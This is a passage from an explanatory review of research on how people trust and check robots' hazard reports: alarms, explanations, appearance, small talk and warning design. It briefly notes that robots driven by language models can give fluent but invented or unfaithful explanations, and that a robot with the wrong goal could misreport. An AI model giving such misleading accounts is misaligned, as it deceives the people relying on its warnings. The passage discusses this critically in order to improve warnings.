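Students' existing attitudes towards robots predicted their trust better when the robot made judgements about people. A teammate role may therefore increase trust in some users and reduce it in others, which a group average would hide. The students rated their trust, so the experiment does not show whether either role made them check more. Calling a robot a teammate could also make people feel that it shares responsibility for checking, although the circuit-board experiment found little sign of this.

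### A robot that declares good intentions

Some of the best evidence on stated intentions comes from research on security robots. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot checking the credentials of three visitors. The robot let visitors in if it could verify them and otherwise told them to return to the security checkpoint. It used a nonlethal device on one of them. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and stated intentions, creating eight versions.

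The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy people judged it to be and how much they trusted it, including their willingness to make themselves vulnerable to it. Its stated intentions affected only how trustworthy people judged it to be. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, people judged the robot more benevolent and higher in integrity when its stated intention was to sacrifice itself for others.

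*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024), a follow-up with 340 people recruited online, found a stronger effect. Participants trusted a security robot more when its stated intentions were benevolent than when they were self-protective. The effect also depended on how much authority the robot had to make decisions. Lyons and colleagues suggest that intentions may matter most when a robot is free to decide how to carry them out.

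Participants in both studies judged a robot that controlled access to a site, but they did not receive warnings, act on them or check anything. The results also need careful interpretation, because a robot's kind words are not its own in the way a person's are. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* cites the objection that automation has no intentions, so a belief in its benevolence is really a belief about its designer.

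A designer's intentions still matter when judging a hazard report, because the simulations of reverse psychology showed how a robot with the wrong goal could misreport. Someone who trusts the designer can reasonably worry less about that, but good intentions don't make a sensor more accurate. A well-meaning robot may even give more false reports than an indifferent one, because a missed fire is so much worse than a needless response. A robot that puts the woman's safety first should report the oven even when it is probably off. Its concern for her is therefore a reason to take each report seriously, but the report still needs to be checked.

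### Small talk with a robot arm

Language models make it easy to give a robot a friendly manner, even if it has no face. Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, tested the effect of small talk with a Panda, the type of industrial arm that supposedly inspected circuit boards in the experiment on social loafing. Fifty-eight people built a structure from plastic pipes and asked the robot for some of the pieces. The robot spoke about the task with everyone, and with half of them it also made small talk, which GPT-4o generated and adapted to their interests.

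People who chatted with the robot reported more rapport with it. All of them responded to its small talk, and 59% asked it questions. They also took longer to finish, but spent a similar amount of time actively working.

In one exchange from the experiment, the robot gave a friendly answer instead of an informative one. A participant asked how many tasks they had completed that day, and the robot replied that it was unsure of the number but that "it feels like we've accomplished a lot together". This is harmless at the end of a building task, but a similar reply would not tell the woman how a robot knows that her oven is on.

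Pineda and colleagues did not test warnings, compliance or checking. Rapport might make people more attentive to a robot's reports, less critical of them, or both. The extra time is a more immediate concern for hazards, since small talk should not delay a warning. Their system addressed a similar problem by always responding to a request for a pipe before making small talk.

### A robot in the room, on a screen or in a headset

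People sometimes comply more with a robot that is physically present than with one on a screen. In an experiment published in 2011, participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They readily greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to fulfil an unusual request when it was in the room. In another experiment, people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after receiving health advice from a robot in front of them than from a robot on video or an on-screen character.

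The unusual request is more relevant to hazard reports than the other one, because it gives people a reason to question it, as a doubtful warning would. If a robot's presence makes people more willing to comply anyway, it could also make them less willing to check its warnings. This is only an inference, because complying with a strange request is not the same as believing a false statement.

Other evidence is less favourable to physical robots. Holbrook and colleagues found no significant difference between a robot in the room and a life-sized projection. Some people have also remembered less of a conversation with a physical robot than of one with a virtual robot, perhaps because the physical robot's novelty distracted them. People could similarly forget parts of a warning that has several details, such as which appliance is hot and how the robot knows.

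Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026), in *Botson*, had six people solve a crossword with help from a small humanoid robot and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT, both using GPT-4o. Participants rated the voice as more helpful (4.33 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the robot) but on average trusted the two equally to give correct answers. The voice sounded more natural and allowed smoother conversation, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of having a body, and six people are too few for any firm conclusion.

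In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) studied 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions, 12 as friends and five as romantic partners. Participants kept a three-week photo diary of situations in which they used a companion or could imagine using one. The researchers then edited the photos to show how a companion might appear there through mixed-reality glasses, and interviewed participants about the edited photos.

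Chen and colleagues identify "misguided spatial action" as one risk, in which a companion's visible place in the room gives its directions more authority than they deserve. A physical robot that comes out of the kitchen has been there, but an avatar can appear beside the oven and point at it without any sensor nearby, so its position is not evidence that it has observed anything. Participants were responding to imagined scenes, so it is still unknown how often people would follow such a companion into danger or check first.

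### Does it help to look human?

The evidence on human likeness is mixed and depends on whether researchers measure trust or compliance. Abu-raddaha and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues in which humanlike physical features had a large effect on trust in AI. But *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites four studies in which human likeness had no significant effect on compliance. In Holbrook's comparison of virtual robots, people likewise deferred to a talking machine as often as to a talking humanoid.

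Agrawal and Williams found that people who perceived a robot security guard as more humanlike complied with it more. That perception may not have caused the compliance, because people who see the same robot as more humanlike may also differ in other ways, such as how readily they obey guards.

A protective role does not necessarily make a humanoid reassuring. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of images of the same street in Seoul and asked which looked safer. Some images contained a small delivery robot and others a humanoid that, according to the instructions, patrolled the street for security and helped pedestrians.

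| Choice | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot safer than no robot | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Humanoid safer than no robot | 19% | 37% | 28% |

People preferred the delivery robot to the one meant to protect them. Both seemed more welcome at night, when pedestrians might need help more, but even then respondents mostly chose streets without the humanoid. Some said it was unfamiliar or might malfunction. These are a small group's first impressions of still images. People could still believe warnings from a robot that looks threatening, and its appearance might even make them more likely to move.

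For hazard reports, a robot's appearance probably matters less than how good people think it is at the task and how unsure they are themselves. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) reaches a similar view from earlier research. People tend to follow robots more on functional tasks, such as estimating a quantity, than on social ones, and social relationships do not seem to override the effects of uncertainty and performance. Whether an oven is on is a functional question, so people may give a good report about the same weight whether it comes from a box or a humanoid.

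### When humanlike cues could backfire

A robot that looks and talks like a person may lead people to expect it to understand things as a person does. If it then reports a cold oven as hot, people could lose more trust in it than in a plain, box-shaped robot that made the same mistake. This is plausible, but trust in the humanlike robot would not necessarily end up lower, because it may have started higher.

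In Guo and Yang's running-score model, a charming robot can lose more trust than a plain one after a failure and still be trusted more. Suppose the charming robot starts with α at 8 and β at 2, for a predicted trust of 0.80, while the plain one starts with both at 5, for a trust of 0.50. If a failure adds 3 to β, trust in the charming robot falls by 0.18, to 0.62, and trust in the plain robot falls by 0.12, to 0.38. Trust in the charming robot would drop below trust in the plain one only if its failure added about 11 to β instead of 3. That could happen if people took the charming robot's mistake as a sign of carelessness or deceit, but not if they were only surprised by it.

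Humanlike cues can also reduce trust if the robot performs them badly, even before it makes a mistake. According to Abu-raddaha and colleagues, Złotowski and colleagues found that people trusted a highly humanlike robot less than a more mechanical-looking one, and that many found it unsettling. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which awkward expressive behaviour made people more vigilant. All the participants were young men, and they met only one design of robot. Vigilance helps someone who has just received a warning if it leads her to check the hazard, but harms her if she stops listening to the robot.

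Too much kindness can also make people suspicious. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) had people or robots offer participants either a cookie or a cookie and two dollars. Participants suspected hidden drawbacks, which the researchers call "phantom costs", in the offer that included money. A household robot that is very attentive for no obvious reason might likewise make its owner suspect a hidden motive, particularly if its manufacturer also sells other appliances, such as ovens.

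The philosopher Sweeney argues in *Trusting social robots* (2022) that a social robot's pretence of being a person both encourages trust and threatens to undermine it. Sweeney proposes basing trust on an independent judgement of the robot's reliability, as one would with any other product. The woman can enjoy a robot's company and still decide whether to get up from her puzzle based on how often its oven reports have been true.

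## What helps people check the right reports?

It is easy to make people check more. The Berlin students checked almost every alarm from the least reliable monitor, but making robots less reliable is not a solution. A useful intervention has to make people check doubtful reports without delaying their response to true, urgent ones. Few experiments measure both effects, so an intervention that improves trust or accuracy in a study may still leave doubtful reports unchecked or slow the response to urgent ones.

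### Warnings that state how likely the hazard is

A plain alarm is either on or off. Engineers often set it to go off at slight signs of danger so that it misses very little, which can make most of its alarms false. A graded warning uses the same sensor data but sorts the alarms into levels, such as red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one, so people can see how strong the signal was.

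In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared a plain alarm with a graded system in a version of the simulated chemical plant. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports the main figures. The plain alarm was right 43% of the time, and participants acted on about 70% of its alarms. In the graded system, red alerts were right 88% of the time and yellow ones 29%. Participants acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones. They ignored more alerts in total than users of the plain alarm did, but most of those were false.

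Wiczorek and Manzey also found that being able to check alerts made participants' decisions about them more accurate with both systems. Checking reduced how much other work participants got done with the plain alarm but not with graded warnings, presumably because those with graded warnings saved their checks for the yellow alerts. Of all the measures, combining graded warnings with a way to check has the best evidence of helping people check selectively.

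The advantage of graded warnings over plain ones may depend on checks being quick. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no such advantage when checking took more effort. This is surprising, because knowing which checks to skip should matter more when each check takes more effort.

In a 2014 experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues gave 44 students a plain alarm, a system with two levels of alert, or one with three. The students had no way to check the alerts. All three systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, and about 29 of those were faulty. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume students could not tell true alerts from false ones at the same level.

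| System | Alerts at each level (share true) | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | 68 (43%) | 38 | about 16 | about 22 |
| Two levels | 16 (88%), 52 (29%) | 16, 12 | about 18 | about 10 |
| Three levels | 16 (88%), 18 (50%), 34 (18%) | 16, 12, 1 | about 20 | about 9 |

Graded warnings significantly reduced needless repairs, but the differences in missed faults were not significant. Students who were given two warning levels ignored 40 yellow warnings, about 12 of which were true. The points scheme penalised missed faults and needless repairs equally, so the students were right to ignore a warning that was 29% likely to be true. If a miss were fifty times as bad as a needless response, as in the oven example, ignoring that warning would be a serious mistake. A label such as "possible" therefore needs to include an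 instruction to check, or people may think they can ignore it.

Wiczorek and colleagues also noticed that students given three alert levels acted on most alerts at the top two and almost none at the lowest. They may have been treating the graded system as a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. An alarm that sounded only for the top two levels would flag 34 containers, 23 of them faulty. Someone who acted on every one of those alarms would miss seven of the 30 faults, while users of the original plain alarm missed about 14 because they ignored so many of its alarms.

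In *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019), people missed the fewest faults with a plain alarm that had a strict threshold, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment with student pilots, also found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Designers who want people to take a robot seriously could therefore start by making it report less often, provided the household can tolerate missing the hazards it stops reporting.

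Grading a report helps only if the grade changes what someone should do. Suppose the oven robot could grade its 68 reports over 1,000 evenings in the careful household, and that 12 of the 14 it called "probable" were true, along with 7 of the 54 it called "possible". In the original oven example, the grades make no difference, because checking is the best choice whether a report has an 86% or a 13% chance of being true.

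The grade does help if delay is harmful. Suppose the woman loses an extra 50 whenever she checks a real hazard before acting. If the reports are ungraded, her best response is to cut the power every time, and she loses 980 on the 49 needless responses. If they are graded, she should cut the power at once for reports marked "probable" and check those marked "possible", which reduces her total loss to about 500.

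### Evidence a person can inspect

A robot can also attach evidence to its report, such as a photograph of the oven dial, the time of a reading or the position of a leak on a floor plan. With the photograph, a person can check the dial on a screen instead of walking to the kitchen.

Alarm research supports giving people something to inspect. The Berlin students largely stopped ignoring unreliable alarms once they could open an image that showed whether a container was faulty. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2003 review by Bliss of his own experiments with alarms that were true 50% to 75% of the time. Up to 52% of people responded to every alarm or to none when they had no other information, compared with at most 12% when they could consult some. In a 2005 experiment by Bustamante, such information also helped people tell true alarms from false ones when only 18% were true.

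The benefit depends on the quality of the evidence as well as its convenience. Suppose the woman loses 0.2 by looking at a photograph instead of 2 by walking to the kitchen. She would then lose about 14 instead of 136 by checking all 68 reports. But if she still loses 1,000 by missing a switched-on oven, checking the photograph is better than cutting the power at once only if she can recognise about 95% of switched-on ovens from it, compared with about 96% for the walk. Reducing the loss from each check tenfold barely lowers the accuracy she needs, so a blurred photograph is a poor substitute for walking to the kitchen.

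A photograph of the dial lets the woman notice when the robot's software has misread a clear picture, but not when a reflection has misled them both. The robot should always include the time the photograph was taken, so that she doesn't mistake this morning's reading for this evening's.

Marking a hazard's location saves people from searching for it, but a wrong mark can draw their attention away from the real danger. Airport baggage screeners missed more knives when an automated explosives detector highlighted another part of the image. A robot should therefore show enough of the room for people to notice hazards it did not mark.

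### Explanations from a scouting robot

A person who cannot inspect the evidence may still learn something from knowing how the robot reached its conclusion. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested this with 160 people recruited online, using an early version of the reconnaissance mission. Each completed three missions of eight buildings. Putting on protective gear took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off. Anyone who met a threat without the gear died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

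Half of the robot designs were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen, so their only errors were calling dangerous buildings safe. The robot gave only its verdict, added a confidence percentage, or listed what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

A one-word verdict can hide a large risk. If the robot is 67% confident that a building is safe, there is a one-in-three chance of a threat. Someone who hears only "safe" might go in unprotected to save a minute. Hearing the percentage should help them see that the minute saved is not worth a one-in-three chance of having to start the mission again.

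The list of sensor readings lets the listener see when sensors disagree, such as when the camera finds no gunmen but the microphone picks up a threatening conversation. After entering a few buildings and learning what was inside, she might also work out that the camera is at fault. She could then doubt the camera and still trust the chemical sensor, which she couldn't do with a single trust score for the whole robot.

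Wang and colleagues found that explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust and the team's performance. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by the same researchers, reached the same overall conclusion with 220 people and added a robot that reported only two sensor readings. (A POMDP is the probabilistic planning model the robot used.) The papers describe such similar experiments that they probably share participants, so the second is not an independent replication.

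Participants had no safe way to look inside a building before deciding about the gear, so the experiments show that explanations can improve how people act on a report, but not that they lead people to check the right reports. The robot also calculated its confidence from its sensor readings. The figure fell when working sensors contradicted the faulty camera, so wrong verdicts tended to come with less confidence. A percentage that a language model adds to a sentence has no such connection to the sensors unless engineers build one.

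The researchers also wrote a template for stating a sensor's error rate, for example that a camera fails to detect gunmen 30% of the time. Neither experiment tested this as a separate type of explanation. It could be particularly useful for judging how likely a hazard is when a robot hasn't reported one.

### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

People may trust a robot more because it explains itself well, even if the explanation contains no evidence. An explanation supports a hazard report only if the robot is more likely to give that explanation when the report is true than when it is false.

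Suppose a language model can produce a plausible story for 95% of the oven robot's true reports and 95% of its false ones. After hearing the story, the woman should still think the report is 28% likely to be true. If the robot instead adds a high temperature reading to 90% of its true reports and 10% of its false ones, a report with that reading is 78% likely to be true, even if the robot words it badly.

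Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that robots' explanations can be convincing but misleading when language models generate them. The model may invent details or give reasons that do not reflect how the robot reached its decision. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, but other results fit the concern. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 46 people worked with an agent whose explanations were either tailored to the team leader or varied at random. People rated the tailored explanations higher for trust, clarity and satisfaction, but the researchers could not show that tailoring improved team performance or people's awareness of the situation. The healthcare robot's detailed account of its records also did not significantly reduce deference.

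Vivid details deserve particular suspicion. In a risk communication study that Wang and colleagues cite, people gave numbers less weight when they also heard an anecdote. If a robot reports a 28% chance that the oven is on and mentions a cloth beside it, the listener may remember the cloth and forget the number. The cloth would make a fire worse, but it does not make the oven any more likely to be on.

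Too much explanation can also delay a response. Mazzola and colleagues note that explanations from language models can be long-winded and that too much transparency can overwhelm people. The robot should state the hazard and the action first, and explain further only if someone asks.

### Matching the warning to its context

A robot that treats every knife as an emergency will annoy people who are cooking. To avoid this, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built a patrol robot that gives a calm message about a knife in a kitchen and an urgent one about a knife in a corridor.

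Software on the robot first marks the important parts of a camera image, and a vision model writes a caption. GPT-4 then assesses how severe the hazard is, how soon someone must act and who can deal with it. It combines these assessments into a risk score from 0 to 10. At 4 or below, the system sends a quiet message to people nearby. At 5 to 7, it also sounds an alarm and notifies someone elsewhere, and at 8 or above it alerts a coordination system as well.

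In more than 60 runs, the robot identified hazards with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for a version that assigned a fixed risk to each object. That is a difference of only about six runs. The alarm never sounded when the score was below 5, which only confirms that the program followed its rule. Under that rule, the alarm would also stay silent if GPT-4 mistook a real gun for a toy.

Oza and colleagues also report 82% trust, 85% understanding of the robot's instructions and a 78% preference for the new system. They do not state how many people took part or how they converted seven-point trust ratings into a percentage. More importantly, participants watched as bystanders and did not have to act. The 82% figure therefore does not show whether anyone would check a doubtful warning or respond quickly to a true one.

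The system could help people respond to urgent warnings by reducing the number of trivial ones. But the three judgements behind the score don't include the probability that the robot has made a mistake. An urgent tone indicates how bad the hazard would be if it were real, but people may take it to mean that the robot is sure. A robot that is only 30% certain it has seen a gun needs to express its uncertainty as well as the danger.

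The system is also slow, taking about 12 seconds on average from image to message, mostly because it sends data to models in the cloud. Gemini 2.0 Flash took about five seconds but was worse at ambiguous cases such as toy guns. A 12-second delay hardly matters for a knife left on a corridor floor, but Oza and colleagues call it marginal for safety when someone has collapsed. They suggest using the faster model for a first assessment and the slower one to resolve doubtful cases, so the robot could give an immediate alert and correct it if necessary.

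### Practice with a robot that fails

Telling people that a machine can be wrong may not change how they use it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared such warnings with direct experience of a machine's errors. In their study, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might make mistakes.

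Participants who had seen the diagnostic aid fail checked more of the relevant information before accepting its later diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The study directly compared what people inspected with what they needed to inspect, which makes it more useful than a study of trust. But it was small, and people who check more in general will also check more correct reports, which is a problem if some of those reports are urgent.

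Experiencing a failure firsthand may affect people's checking more than watching one. The video of the cat-feeding robot making a mistake did not significantly change how often people checked, whereas participants in the Bahner experiment worked with the faulty aid themselves.

Webb and Hunt suggest training rescue teams before a mission on what their robots can do and where the robots may fail. They leave open whether this should happen hours, days or weeks in advance. The training also aims to make people more confident in the robot, so instructors would need to make sure that this confidence did not discourage people from checking its reports in situations where it may fail.

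A household could practise for both false alarms and missed hazards. Planting a false report teaches people to look before cutting the power, and deliberately switching the oven on tests whether the robot notices. The oven test needs many repetitions. A robot that notices 91% of the time, roughly the rate at which the nightly walk to check the kitchen becomes unnecessary, would still pass 32 tests in a row about 5% of the time. Manufacturers are better placed than families to do that much testing.

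In the careful household, four unannounced false drills a year would also reduce the share of true reports from 28% to about 24%. It would be better to hold the drills before the robot starts work and tell people the result after each one.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require that those people get practice in checking reports. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

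### Judging first, and answering for the decision

Another way to make people think is to ask for their own judgement before they hear the robot's report. If they hear the report first, they may see what it led them to expect. Someone who has already read a dial as "off" will notice if the robot reports something different.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others that make people pause over AI advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Together, the three approaches reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

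Answering before hearing the robot does not guarantee independent judgment. People in the drone experiment answered first and still usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The experiment had no comparison group that heard the robot first, so it cannot show whether answering first helped.

A person's first judgement from memory may not be very useful when the hazard is in another room. The robot could instead show the woman a photograph of the oven and ask whether it is on before giving its own interpretation. She would then have to read the dial rather than just approve that interpretation. This should suit an oven but not a gas leak, where even a short question wastes time.

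Personal accountability gives people a reason to check reports. The attempt to make pilots feel more accountable in the engine-fire study had no significant effect, but in a later experiment Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced automation bias by making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Accountability can also make people stop to check a warning when they should act on it immediately. A pilot who expects to defend every sudden climb might hesitate over a collision advisory that the rules require her to obey at once. Employers should therefore hold people responsible for following the right procedure, which sometimes means not checking. They also should not assume that someone checked a report just because records show she opened a photograph.

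### People who cannot check by looking

People who cannot see a photograph cannot use it to check a report. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Participants practised in a laboratory, then used the app at home, at work and elsewhere for ten days. The researchers analysed 418 interactions.

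Checking an answer with the same app could take a lot of work. Conversations typically lasted three turns, but one lasted 21. Participants had to retake photographs and clarify ambiguous answers, while the app gave them little or no help pointing the camera. Its answers were more than ten times as long as what participants typed or said. A blind person could photograph an oven, hear a long description of the kitchen and not realise that the dial was outside the picture.

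Participants wanted better ways to verify answers when the stakes were high. Ten of the 11 had already used Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers, and several used Seeing AI, another AI app, or Aira, a sighted-assistance service. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected only conversations with Be My AI, so the 418 interactions do not show how often participants turned to another app or a sighted person.

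The best second source depends on what might have gone wrong. If the photograph doesn't show the dial, a new photograph can help, but another question about the same one can't. If the app misread a good photograph, a different app may catch the mistake. A sighted person on a live video call can help with both problems by asking the user to move the camera, but the call takes time and lets someone else see into the user's home.

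Touch may be better than any of these. A robot could tell a blind user which knob to feel and where its raised mark should be when the oven is off, so that she could verify the report without relying on another camera. The robot should not direct her to touch a surface that might be hot.

Sighted people are in much the same position when a robot reports carbon monoxide. To check the report, they need a separate detector, a reading they can understand or a colleague with the right instrument. If staying to check would be dangerous, they should leave first and let someone with protective equipment do it.

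### A better oven warning

"You seem to have left the oven on after dinner, and there's a cloth near it" sounds helpful, but it does not tell the woman what the robot sensed or what she should do. A more useful warning would be:

> The oven may be on. At 7:40, I measured 60°C at the oven door, but I could not see the dial. The door would also be warm if you had just switched the oven off. About 30% of my reports like this have been true. I saw no smoke, so you have time to look. The dial should point straight up if the oven is off.

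The warning includes an innocent explanation for the reading, which helps the recipient choose a good check. The oven door would feel warm whether the oven was on or had just turned off, but the dial would show which.

The wording of the probability also matters. Wang and colleagues cite research on medical decisions in which people performed better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", though they said they preferred words. A report that says "may be on" and then gives a percentage combines the wording people prefer with the format that helped them perform better.

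The 30% has to come from a record of how earlier reports turned out. A manufacturer could pool data from many households to get a larger record, but the average would be misleading for unusually careful or careless ones. The robot could start with an estimate for similar homes and update it whenever someone confirms whether the oven was on.

A language model could still make the warning sound natural, but it should not supply the temperature, the time or the percentage. Engineers could take those figures from the sensors and the robot's records, then block any message that changes them. They could also let the woman interrupt after the first sentence, since the whole warning takes about 25 seconds to say aloud.

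A carbon monoxide warning needs a different order:

> Leave the house now. My carbon monoxide sensor reads above its alarm level. You cannot see or smell this gas, so do not stay to check. Call the fire service from outside.

This version leaves out the percentage, because she should go even if the sensor is often wrong. The robot can give the reading and the sensor's record to the fire service, who can check them with their own instruments while she waits outside.
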